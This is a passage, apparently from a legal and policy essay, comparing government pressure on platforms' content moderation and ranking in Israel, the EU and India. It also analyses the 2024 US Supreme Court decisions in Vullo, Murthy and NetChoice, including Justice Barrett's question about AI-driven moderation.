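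The judgment matters more in the countries that remain in the Convention. Pavli wrote that it appears to be the Court's first to deal directly with the rights and responsibilities of a major platform. *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (McGonagle, 2025) places it in a growing line of cases on platforms' own freedom of expression. The judgment could help Google persuade courts elsewhere not to enforce the Russian penalties. The judges added that platforms which curate content with algorithms owe duties of care, which leaves room for regulation such as the EU's. They did not have to decide whether an order to demote a video, rather than block it, would also violate the Convention.

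Nobody can challenge Russia's 2023 recommendation law at the European Court of Human Rights, because it came into force after Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. The same is true of YouTube's severe slowdown in Russia in the summer of 2024. Alexander Khinshtein, a senior member of parliament, announced that speeds would fall by up to 70% as a measure against the platform. Other officials blamed Google for neglecting its servers in the country. The government published no order that Google or YouTube's viewers could have appealed.

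## 2021 to 2026: official request channels in Israel, the European Union and India

Russia slowed YouTube down without publishing an order. Officials in Israel, the European Union and India usually make requests through channels with written procedures, so it is possible to compare who may ask a platform to act, what they may ask for, who checks the request, and whether the speaker learns that the state was involved.

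| Channel | Who asks | For what | Who checks | Does the speaker find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Cyber Unit referral | State prosecutors, mostly for security agencies | Removal of posts that seem to break both Israeli law and the platform's rules | Prosecutors, then the platform | Usually not |
| EU: order against illegal content | A national court or authority | Action against specific illegal items | Depends on national law, but the order must give reasons | Yes, the platform must tell them |
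| EU: systemic risk rules | European Commission | Changes to the service, including its ranking | EU courts, if the platform appeals | Not if the change applies to everyone |
| India: blocking order | Central government ministries | Blocking on grounds such as security and public order | A committee of officials | Often not, because the process is confidential |
| India: Sahyog notice | Central and state agencies, including police | Removal of content the agency considers unlawful | Senior officials, after the notice has gone out | The rules do not require it |

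### Israel's voluntary referrals

Israel's State Attorney's Office, which runs the country's prosecutions, set up a Cyber Unit in September 2015. The High Court of Justice, in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021), describes two ways the unit acts against online content. Under a 2017 law, its lawyers can ask a judge to make providers block sites for offences such as illegal gambling, drug dealing and the activity of terrorist organisations. That law does not cover incitement, threats or harassment in general, and bills that would have let judges order the removal of such posts failed. The unit instead asks platforms to remove those posts.

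Security agencies send the unit most of its material. An examiner and then a lawyer check each post against three conditions. First, the post must appear to be a crime under Israeli law. Second, it must break the platform's own terms, and there must be some further reason to report it, such as a chance that it will go viral. Third, the harm from the post must outweigh the value of leaving it up. Reporting a post about a judge or senior civil servant requires the director's approval, and reporting one about an elected official requires the State Attorney's. The procedure is far more careful than the one Rhode Island's book commission followed, but no judge takes part and the speaker gets no hearing.

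The unit sent 2,241 reports in 2016 and 19,606 in 2019, and the share of reported posts that platforms removed rose from 76.5% to about 90%. A single report could contain dozens of links, so the number of reported posts may have been much higher. The state said about 99% of its 2018 reports concerned terrorism or incitement to violence. Platforms may have removed most of the reported posts because the unit chose its cases well, or because they disliked refusing prosecutors.

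Two Israeli rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, asked the court to stop the referrals because no statute authorised them. The state replied that anyone can report a post and that the platform makes the decision, so a referral has no governmental force.

Justice Hanan Melcer, who wrote the main opinion in April 2021, rejected that reply and held that a referral is a governmental act that needs a legal basis. A private person who reports a post is in a different position from an agency that deals with the platform constantly and may act against it in other ways. Several platforms also gave the unit's reports priority.

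Melcer found legal authority for the referrals in the government's residual power, which lets it act where no statute assigns the task. That power cannot justify violating a basic right, so the outcome depended on whether the referrals violated freedom of expression. Melcer held that the petitioners had not shown this. He reasoned that the platforms removed the posts, that no one had proved they were not deciding independently, and that some of the posts came from bots, which have no right to free expression.

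The petitioners had little chance of producing the proof Melcer wanted, because the unit did not keep proper records of its reports and users did not know it had reported them. The petitioners could have brought the platforms into the case, and the court blamed them for not doing so, but a platform has little reason to testify that it obeys prosecutors. Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'* quotes the group's lawyer, who objected that users could neither defend themselves nor learn of the state's role. The legal scholars Shadmy and Shany (2021) called the decision significant but deeply flawed.

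Melcer wrote that the state was acting "although at times just barely, within the bounds of the law". He recommended that it publish the unit's procedure, document the posts, put more detail in its transparency reports, consider a statute and set up some oversight. President Esther Hayut agreed that referrals are governmental acts, but would have dismissed the petition without deciding whether they were lawful, because there was too little evidence.

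In *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable?*, published on the law and security website Lawfare, Keller (2022) describes similar police units around the world, whose requests platforms grant under their own terms of service. She notes that the Cyber Unit, unlike the Rhode Island commission, made no threats, which would complicate a challenge in the United States too. An American court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about the FBI might still find coercion, because the unit belongs to a prosecutors' office.

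### What leaked Meta records show

Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*, based on internal Meta data from whistleblowers, reported in April 2025 that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Meta removed more than 90,000 posts in response to the requests, in an average of 30 seconds. Every request contained the same text, regardless of what the posts said, and linked to an average of 15 items. Only 1.3% of the requests concerned users in Israel, while 21.1% concerned users in Egypt and 16.6% users in Jordan.

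Drop Site News is openly hostile to the Israeli campaign, and its figures don't show how many of the posts were incitement. Someone could have checked the posts before sending a standard letter. The outlet also reports about 38.8 million further takedowns through expanded automation, but doesn't show how many were related to Israel's requests. Still, 30 seconds is very little time for an independent decision, and Melcer's ruling depended on independence. The whistleblowers also say that Meta trains its moderation software on its decisions about government reports. If so, one granted request could affect later posts that no official has seen.

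Most of these removals would be missing from Meta's count of content restricted under local law, because that count excludes posts that break Meta's own rules. Meta's public page on Israel lists restrictions in batches of a few items to dozens, such as 51 items that the State Attorney's Office reported as violating a court order.

*Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) reports that during the war with Iran, the State Attorney's Office asked Meta to remove posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, posts supporting Iran's retaliation and images of missile strikes. In some cases it claimed only that the content broke Meta's rules, not that it broke Israeli law. The procedure the state had described to the court required a violation of both. Either the state has changed the procedure or its staff did not always follow it.

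Meta granted some of these requests. Its spokesperson said that anyone can report a post, that Meta judges every report by its policies, and that it is wrong to imply anything improper. But those policies restrict praise of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Meta lists as a dangerous organisation, and allow praise of the Israeli and American armed forces. An official who asks Meta only to enforce its own rules can therefore get posts from one side of the war removed.

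The stakes are higher during elections. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*, police announced in October 2026, shortly before a parliamentary election, that a joint operation with the State Attorney's Office had uncovered a network of suspicious X accounts and that some had been removed. Foreign influence is a real threat in Israel, and researchers had already linked accounts posing as Israelis to Iran. But the public has to trust officials, who answer to the government standing for re-election, to distinguish fake accounts from merely annoying ones. The State Comptroller's *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026) found that as of March Israel had no comprehensive policy on the threat and no authority in charge of the response.

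### The EU's rules for official orders

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets stricter terms for official orders. In the text the Council of the EU published, an order against illegal content must cite its legal basis, explain why the item is illegal, identify the authority and the exact item, and tell both the platform and the speaker how to challenge it. The order may cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. The platform must then tell the speaker about the order and the reasons for it.

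These conditions apply only to orders. Anyone, including a ministry, can instead send a platform a notice that a post is illegal, and the platform's explanation to the author has to name the sender only where strictly necessary. Officials can also report a post under the platform's own rules, as the Cyber Unit does. An EU government could therefore still seek a post's removal without telling the author it was involved.

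### What the Act lets the Commission demand of ranking

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content, harm to public health, and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against these risks. The Digital Services Act lists adapting recommendation systems as one possible measure.

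Lawful posts can add to a risk of this kind. For example, if many people share angry and partly mistaken posts about a minister's handling of a flood, someone could call that a danger to public security. The Act does not define a negative effect on civic discourse, so the Commission has considerable room to decide whether a platform has done enough. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue, which would have been almost $10 billion for Meta based on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion.

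The Act also limits the Commission. Measures must take account of freedom of expression, and platforms have no general duty to monitor what users post. Unlike Chinese law, the Act doesn't require platforms to promote official values. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued in 2024 that the Commission may press for changes that apply regardless of a post's content, but may not use the risk rules to suppress lawful speech because of what it says. His reading would rule out a multiplier for posts about the flood but allow, for example, a limit on how fast any post can spread. The EU's courts have not yet settled where this limit on the Commission lies.

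In a crisis, meaning a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require platforms to assess their part in the threat and act against it, if a board of national regulators recommends this. The European Parliament traces this power to Russia's war against Ukraine and the manipulation of information around it. The platform chooses the measures, but the Commission can tell it to reconsider any that the Commission finds ineffective. The Commission must publish its decision, and the requirement lasts at most three months, with one possible extension of up to three more.

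Users and researchers have some ways to check the results. Platforms must explain the main factors in their rankings, large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and approved researchers can request data on systemic risks. The people posting about the flood could not detect a drop in their posts' reach, but an outside team with this access could look for one.

### What the Commission has demanded so far

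The European Commission came closest to recommending demotion by subject in its 2024 guidelines on elections, which suggested that large platforms reduce the prominence of election disinformation, such as posts that fact-checkers had found false. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission expects a platform that ignores them to show that its own measures work equally well, which most platforms would find harder than following the guidelines.

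The Commission's formal cases have been more cautious. On December 17, 2024, eleven days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok. It is examining how TikTok handled paid political content and the risk that coordinated accounts would exploit its recommendation system. It also ordered TikTok to preserve internal data on election risks. In this case, it did not tell TikTok to rank any candidate higher or lower.

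In January 2025, as part of its inquiry into X, the Commission asked the company for internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and told it to keep records of later changes. A year later, the Commission extended the inquiry to X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok. If X changed a ranking weight after a call from a government, these records might reveal it. They also give the Commission detailed knowledge of X's ranking, which it could use to pressure the company.

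The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users, that its advertising database was inadequate and that it had obstructed researchers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the ticks and 90 to fix the other two problems. None of the violations concerned which opinions X shows or how it ranks them.

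In February 2026 the Commission told TikTok, in preliminary findings, that its design was addictive and that it should adapt its recommendation system, among other changes. A less addictive feed might show different political posts, but the Commission based its demand on users' health and did not single out any viewpoint.

### Breton's letter and the charge of censorship

The strongest evidence against the Commission is a letter to Elon Musk from Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Breton published it on August 12, 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Jones (2024) reports that Breton reminded Musk of a "legal obligation" to limit the amplification of harmful content in connection with events such as live streams. According to National Review, the letter said such content might "increase the risk profile of X" if the company did not address it.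 Breton also mentioned the proceedings already open against X and said he would not hesitate to use the Commission's powers.

Under the four factors that American courts use, Breton's letter looks much more like coercion than Senator Warren's letter to Amazon does. Like Warren, Breton could not punish anyone on his own, but his department was running the case against X, and he named the law and its possible consequences. He wrote before the interview began, so he could not have been complaining about illegal content in it. X broadcast the interview anyway, and Musk mocked the letter.

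Fox Business' *EU regulator wasn't cleared to warn Musk against amplifying 'harmful content'* relayed a report that Breton had sent the letter without the Commission's approval. He resigned the following month. In *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act* (2024), an open letter, the free-expression groups ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that X has to assess and reduce risks but objected to how Breton had used that duty. They wanted enforcement to be based on evidence rather than political sentiment, and asked the EU to consider the effects outside its borders.

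Three days after the letter, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee (2024) accused Breton of veiled threats against speech that the US Constitution protects. In a report the following July, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) argued that the Act imposes censorship worldwide because its penalties are too large for platforms to risk refusing. Global platforms often apply one set of rules everywhere, so a change made for Europe can affect what Americans see.

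The Commission replies that the Act itself does not ban any speech, since other EU and national laws define what is illegal, and that it applies only to services in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now in charge of the Act, said the fine against X protected users the company had deceived and had nothing to do with censorship.

The committee overstates the Commission's powers when it writes that a threat to public security lets regulators temporarily shut down a platform. It quotes the Act's definition of a crisis, but the crisis article lets the platform choose its measures and does not provide for a shutdown. Only a court can order a temporary block, under a separate procedure for companies that keep breaking the Act. The Commission's answer is also incomplete, because a platform that fears a fine over risks to "civic discourse" may demote lawful posts, and the public decisions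 would not reveal this.

The American government has also applied pressure in this dispute. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four European and British campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

### India's two routes

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order platforms to block content on grounds such as national security, foreign relations and public order. Company staff who disobey risk up to seven years in prison. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that orders can come from the technology ministry under rules from 2009 or from the broadcasting ministry under rules from 2021. Under the 2009 rules, a committee of officials considers each request and should normally offer a hearing, though this can be skipped in emergencies. India's Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015, in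 *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, partly because of these safeguards. But the process is confidential, so people whose content is blocked often cannot read or challenge the order.

Agencies also use section 79, which normally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. A platform loses that protection if it does not act after an agency notifies it of unlawful content. Since October 2024 officials have sent these notices through a portal called Sahyog, Hindi for "cooperation". According to Drishti IAS, a coaching company for civil service candidates, 65 intermediaries, every state and seven central agencies had connected to the portal by April 2025. Section 79 does not require a committee or a hearing, and officials can send a notice for a breach of any law, not just on the grounds listed in section 69A.

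In theory, a platform in India can ignore a notice and defend the post in court. Rhode Island's judges said much the same about Silverstein, the book wholesaler, before the US Supreme Court reversed their decision. The platform's risk is larger than Silverstein's, because it could be held liable for a post worth almost nothing to it.

X sued, arguing that the government could order takedowns only under section 69A, which includes safeguards. The government replied that Sahyog merely helps agencies and platforms work together, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. On September 24, 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the petition in a 351-page judgment. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* quotes him calling Sahyog "an instrument of public good" and accuses him of paying lip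 service to constitutional limits.

Nagaprasanna held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the free speech that India's constitution guarantees to citizens. This prevented the party best placed to object from making that argument, since the people who wrote the posts do not receive the notices. *Due Diligence over Due Process?* (Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey) explains that he treated the rule behind the notices as a valid duty of care for platforms, neither vague nor arbitrary. He also warned against importing American free speech law, writing that "American jurisprudential thought cannot be transplanted" into Indian constitutional law (Bose 2025, *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*). He was entitled to reject American precedents, but X's main argument rested on an Indian statute and an Indian Supreme Court decision.

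X appealed. It told the court that it had received 29,118 government requests to remove content between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X cited these figures to rebut the judge's suggestion that it meant to defy Indian law. Israel's Cyber Unit achieved almost the same rate in 2019 without any power to punish a refusal. The figure also supports X's complaint, because X granted about nine in ten requests even though it considers many of them unlawful.

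Since November 2025, only senior officials may send section 79 notices, which must state the legal basis and identify the content, and a higher official reviews them every month. This partly answers X's criticism, although the reviewer belongs to the government that sent the notice. The three-hour deadline of February 2026 then weakened the procedure, because it leaves a platform's lawyers so little time to decide whether a satirical video, for example, is lawful that the safe choice is to block it.

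The February rules also require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Services that generate such content must label it and embed lasting data about its origin. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Labelling is milder than removal because viewers can still see or hear the content and judge it. But a platform that knowingly lets unlabelled content through can lose its legal protection, so the labelling duty also gives platforms a reason to block doubtful posts.

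### When law replaces pressure and when it strengthens it

A statute does not stop officials from making informal requests if those requests are easier and work as well. The Cyber Unit could go to a judge about the offences in the 2017 law, but it generally tried a voluntary referral first and did not need a judge if the platform complied. India had a blocking process with a committee and a hearing, but its agencies adopted a second process without them. The EU's rules for orders are the best of those compared here, but European officials can avoid them by sending a notice or citing the platform's terms. For law to replace informal pressure, the duty to give reasons and tell the speaker would have to cover every official request, including informal ones.

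Officials can make a stronger legal threat when the duty is vague, the penalty is large and the officials who talk to the company also influence whether it has to pay. Breton's letter met all of these conditions. So did the Indian technology ministry's October 2026 advisory to Meta about its algorithms, because the ministry also writes the rules that Meta's legal protection depends on. A precise law is harder to use this way, because an official who threatens to enforce a ban on a particular kind of illegal post has to name a post that breaks it.

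Published law still makes government pressure easier to challenge. Anyone could compare Breton's letter with the Digital Services Act and argue that he had gone beyond it, and X can challenge its fine in the EU's courts. But someone whose post Meta removed after a referral from Israel's Cyber Unit may never learn that there was a government request to challenge.

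## 2024: three Supreme Court decisions

An American who learns that an official pressed a company over her speech can sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided three cases that largely determine how far such a lawsuit gets. *NRA v. Vullo* (May 30) was about what counts as coercion, *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 26) about who may sue, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 1) about whether a feed is the platform's own speech.

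### The regulator and the insurers

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In October 2017 her department began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. The policy covered New Yorkers who injured or killed someone with a gun, even if they had used more than reasonable force. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the investigators found within weeks that the policy was probably illegal and that the NRA was promoting insurance without a licence.

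In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleged that Vullo then met senior executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She allegedly listed technical violations in Lloyd's business and made clear that it could avoid liability for them by helping her campaign against gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut back its NRA business, and in return, according to the complaint, the department would aim its enforcement only at the parts of Lloyd's that served the NRA.

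On April 19 Vullo publicly issued guidance letters to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA and to manage the "reputational risks". A press release from Governor Andrew Cuomo quoted her urging companies to join those that had already cut ties. Over the rest of the year Lloyd's and two other insurance companies signed settlements in which they admitted breaking New York insurance law, paid penalties and agreed to limit their dealings with the NRA. The NRA said several banks also withdrew their bids for its business.

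Vullo's alleged targets were insurers, which do not distribute the NRA's speech as Silverstein distributed paperbacks. She had not asked anyone to stop printing the NRA's magazine or to cancel its annual meeting. The Second Circuit dismissed the case in 2022, partly because it found the letters even-handed and thought Vullo was simply enforcing insurance law.

### What the justices held

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under its test, the complaint must describe behaviour that, in context, "could be reasonably understood" by the recipient "to convey a threat of adverse government action". The official must also have acted "in order to punish or suppress" the plaintiff's speech.

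Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion used the four factors from the Ninth Circuit's decision in Senator Warren's case as a useful but incomplete guide. She treated an offer of leniency in return for compliance as equivalent to a threat of prosecution, because both put the same pressure on a company. Vullo could punish illegal policies and criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked, but she could not use her enforcement powers to stifle its advocacy, even though the insurers had broken the law.

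Sotomayor wrote that the Court "does not break new ground", a line that Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* (2024) quotes with approval. Lakier thinks the ruling does break new ground, because she reads it as forbidding every intentional attempt to get around the First Amendment with a threat or a promise, however small the threat and even if the company ignores it.

In NRA v. Vullo, Sotomayor treated the company's reaction as only one clue to whether the official was coercing or persuading. The threat in Vullo's guidance letters was fairly weak. No New York law specifically forbids a company from neglecting its reputation, so Vullo might have struggled to punish a bank that ignored the letters. A court that required an overwhelming threat, like the one that ruled for the borough in the New Hope billboard case, would probably have dismissed the NRA's claim.

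Lakier concludes that a legislator can coerce, particularly a committee chair who controls hearings or funding. So can an official who privately threatens to hold a hostile press conference unless a company drops a speaker. But she thinks the Fifth Circuit was wrong to find the FBI's requests coercive largely because the FBI is a law enforcement agency, since Sotomayor wrote that an official's power is relevant but not decisive. In her view, officials also remain free to criticise, so Biden could accuse platforms of killing people as long as he did not threaten them with a penalty.

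### Narrower readings

Other readers found less in the opinion. Lakier cites Bambauer, who wrote the 2015 article against jawboning, as saying that the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds and had disappointed people who hoped for a framework. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* calls the reach of the decision uncertain. In its *Murthy* brief, the digital rights group EFF had urged the justices to make clear that an official's intent to coerce is highly relevant. It concluded that they had not directly done so.

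On intent, Lakier has the stronger argument, because the words "in order to" make the official's purpose part of the test. Her claim about weak threats is more of a prediction. Vullo could open investigations, refer companies for prosecution and negotiate large penalties, and Lloyd's allegedly did what she wanted, so the justices did not have to decide what happens when a company ignores a hint from an official with little power. Sotomayor also wrote that people are less likely to disregard an official with greater and more direct authority, so a lower court that wants to keep weighing the force of a threat can quote her.

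The allegations vary in strength. If Vullo made the offer to Lloyd's, it was clearly a bargain. Her letters went to companies that had not been at those meetings, and a bank that knew nothing of the offer might have read its letter as advice. Sotomayor considered the allegations as a whole, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to criticise the Second Circuit for taking them one at a time. Considering them together makes sense when one official runs the whole campaign, but it leaves some doubt about whether the letters alone would have been enough to show coercion.

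### The damages claim

The ruling only allowed the NRA to continue its lawsuit. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true because it had not yet presented any evidence. Lakier notes that some of the allegations came from a confidential source, and by December 2024 the two sides were disputing key facts.

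Vullo's other defence was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right "clearly established" at the time, meaning that earlier decisions had put the question beyond debate. The Supreme Court left this issue to the Second Circuit, which ruled for Vullo on July 17, 2025.

Judge Denny Chin wrote that earlier cases had involved pressure on speakers or on businesses that carried speech. Police had gone to a filmmaker's home about a film he had posted online, a village official had threatened a chamber of commerce over an advertisement in its newspaper, and Molinari had sent his fax to the billboard company. Chin reasoned that in 2018 no decision had clearly established that a regulator could violate the First Amendment by pressing insurers over policies that were not speech. He called Backpage's case against Sheriff Dart a closer call, but distinguished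 it because Dart had tried to stop people from buying advertisements, which are speech.

Chin also argued that Vullo could hardly be expected to have known better when his own court had found no violation in 2022. That mistake is some evidence that the law was unclear, although it cannot have misled Vullo, who acted four years earlier. The broader problem is that an official who applies pressure indirectly gets more protection than one who writes directly to the billboard company. Chin denied that officials could escape liability simply by finding a novel method, but his reasoning relied heavily on how novel Vullo's method was.

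The NRA asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the justices refused on February 23, 2026, without explanation or public dissent. The NRA had won unanimously in 2024 but could not collect damages from Vullo, and no jury heard what happened at the Lloyd's meetings.

This immunity should be less useful to state officials who press platforms, because a platform carries its users' speech much as a book distributor does. After *Vullo*, regulators are also on notice about pressing other businesses. Federal officials have a stronger defence. Congress has authorised damages for constitutional violations by state officials, but Lakier explains that no equivalent law covers First Amendment violations by federal ones. People who object to federal pressure can usually seek only an injunction, which governs future conduct.

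### Why the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not sue

Missouri, Louisiana and the five individuals wanted an injunction of this kind against the Biden administration. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, found that no plaintiff had standing, so she did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. According to Lakier, Barrett did not cite the 1963 Rhode Island ruling or *Vullo*.

A plaintiff has standing if she has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. Barrett considered traceability first because past restrictions could help to predict future ones. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted her posts on it. EFF notes that the plaintiff did not have to show that the official had named her posts.

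The Fifth Circuit had reasoned more loosely that government pressure probably influenced the platforms' decisions in general. Barrett objected that the lower courts had made no findings about what caused any individual restriction. The platforms had moderated similar posts for years and had tightened their rules before the officials became involved. They also consulted outside experts and had their own commercial reasons to act, so any given restriction might have happened without government pressure.

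The plaintiffs also had to show a real and immediate risk that officials would cause new restrictions. Most of the pressure had concerned Covid, and the officials appeared to have stopped. The continuing effects of earlier pressure were not enough.

Barrett also doubted that an injunction would help. It would bind the officials, but the platforms could still enforce their policies, including any they had first adopted under coercion.

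Finally, the plaintiffs argued that they had a right to hear other people whom the platforms had silenced. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*, and limited such claims to listeners with a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. Otherwise almost any social media user could have sued over almost any deleted post.

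These plaintiffs had received more help than most. As EFF points out, the evidence ran to over 26,000 pages and still did not clearly tie an official's request to the restriction of a plaintiff's post. EFF regularly complains that courts demand proof of standing too early, but it thought the main problem in this case was weak evidence.

### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. National Review reports that they would have found standing and ruled on First Amendment grounds for at least one plaintiff, Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana whose pages and groups Facebook had restricted. Barrett had acknowledged that Hines had the best evidence of the five.

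Alito argued that Jill Hines needed to show only that government pressure was one likely cause of the restrictions on her posts. Facebook had tightened its rules while the White House was pressing it, and the new rules would predictably restrict posts like hers. He also thought the risk of more restrictions was real when she sued in 2022.

On the First Amendment question, Alito found the White House's methods more subtle than Vullo's but equally coercive. Facebook depended on the government in several ways, including for its legal protection under Section 230. He warned that officials who read the two decisions together would conclude that they could get away with coercion if it was sophisticated enough.

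Alito's approach to causation fits the emails, which show that Facebook rarely acted for a single reason. But the approach would be hard to limit. If officials discuss a policy with a platform and the platform later tightens it, everyone whose post falls under the new version might have a claim, including many people whose posts the platform would have restricted anyway.

### A demoted post under *Murthy*

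Suppose that the post criticising the handling of a flood appears in the United States, that the minister is a cabinet secretary, and that her department has privately persuaded or frightened the platform into halving the scores of posts on the subject. The author notices only that few people are reading her post. To get an injunction, she would have to establish the following:

| What she must show | The facts she needs | Who has them |
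|---|---|---|
| Injury | The platform lowered her post's rank, and when | The platform |
| Traceability | The department pressed this platform about the flood before that date | The department and the platform |
| Future harm | The department is likely to cause more demotions | The department and the platform |
| Remedy | The platform would restore her rank if the pressure ended | The platform |

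She has none of these facts. A lawsuit could force the department and the platform to hand over documents, but a judge usually dismisses a complaint before that stage if it does not already contain enough facts to be plausible. Lakier finds that nearly all the recent jawboning cases against officials and platforms failed this way. The Missouri plaintiffs got documents, but they had at least seen platforms remove posts and suspend accounts.

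The requirement of future harm also fits ranking poorly. A year after a single request, the department may have stopped contacting the platform while the multiplier still applies. Under Barrett's reasoning, the author's injury would probably come from past pressure, which does not support an injunction, even though each new post she writes loses readers. If the platform had instead lowered the weight of replies for everyone, she would also have to show that it did so because of the department and not as ordinary tuning.

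There is a good reason for Barrett's rule. Many people who suspect a platform demoted them are wrong, and if they could sue by showing only poor reach and a meeting between officials and the platform, courts would be full of such cases. But the rule depends on what plaintiffs can find out, so it excludes the people whom officials have silenced most discreetly along with those who were never demoted.

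Under *Vullo*, an official breaks the law by making a threat, even if the company ignores it, but under *Murthy* a user can generally sue only if she can show that the threat affected her. The company that received the threat can sue much more easily. Lakier argues that it can sue over the interference with its own editorial decisions, without showing that it gave in. For a platform, this depends on whether arranging a feed is an editorial decision.

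### Feeds as the platform's own speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021, after platforms suspended Donald Trump. The laws restricted large platforms' ability to remove, rank and label posts, and required the platforms to explain certain decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sued both states.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform makes something expressive when it compiles and orders other people's posts, as a newspaper editor does with other people's writing. Four justices joined her whole opinion, as Reason reports. She wrote that Texas could not interfere with feeds such as Facebook's merely because it wanted a different balance of views.

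The Court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the laws in their entirety, but the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds, not at other services the laws might cover. Kagan suggested that transmitting direct messages, for example, might not be expressive in the way curating a feed is. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back. Goldman (2024), a law professor, called Kagan's opinion a "rousing celebration" of free speech online but expected a final answer to take years. Alito, who agreed only with the result, described most of what Kagan wrote about feeds as not binding.

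Kagan also said in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they seem to want without applying the platform's own content standards. Barrett made the same reservation in a separate opinion. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, complained that nobody was proposing such an algorithm.

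That complaint is only partly right, because the predicted reactions behind most feeds are close to what Kagan and Barrett described, but platforms add their own weights and multipliers. A multiplier that demotes posts about the flood is plainly a content standard. The weight given to a reply is harder to classify, because the platform chooses it, but usually to keep people on the app rather than to express a view. Most feeds therefore mix predicted reactions with the platform's own judgement, and the Court did not say how much of that judgement a feed needs for First Amendment protection.

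Oddly, this can mean a platform that demotes posts it considers false or hateful has a strong claim to First Amendment protection, while one that shows people whatever they click on may have a weak claim or none.

### Barrett's question about AI

Barrett then asked what happens if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove hateful content. She reasoned that when people at the company decide which views are hateful and use software to find them, the software is carrying out their decision. But if a large language model determines what "hateful" means, she doubted that any human being had made the kind of choice the First Amendment protects. Alito raised a similar doubt.

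The question applied to a real feed by 2026, when X was ranking posts with the model adapted from Grok. A court can examine an engineer's decision to multiply the scores of posts on a subject by 0.5, but when a trained model gives the same posts a lower score, perhaps no one at the company chose that outcome or can explain it.

A reasonable answer to Barrett is that a company makes choices when it picks a model, writes its instructions, checks the results and keeps using it, much as a publisher does by hiring an editor and trusting her taste. This argument gets weaker the less the company checks the results.

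### Why the platform's rights matter for jawboning

If a feed is the platform's own speech, an official who threatens the platform over its ranking is attacking the platform's rights as well as its users'. The platform can then sue, and it already has the emails and meeting notes that the flood post's author lacks. Its ability to sue matters even more when officials want a company to promote something. Lakier notes that no court had yet ruled on coerced promotion, and that the platform would probably have to bring such a case because it is hard to identify an injured speaker. Promoting one post pushes others down, but their authors would find that very hard to prove.

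A platform with rights may still choose not to use them. Visa and Mastercard went along with Dart, and it was Backpage that sued.

If a feed is not the platform's speech, legislators can regulate it more directly. EPIC, an American privacy group, reads *Moody* as protecting only moderation that follows a platform's community guidelines and leaving everything else to be analyzed separately. The group sees room for laws that give users more control over their feeds or let other companies offer alternative ones. Kosseff (2024) reads the decision more broadly, as reaffirming the Court's hands-off approach to online speech.

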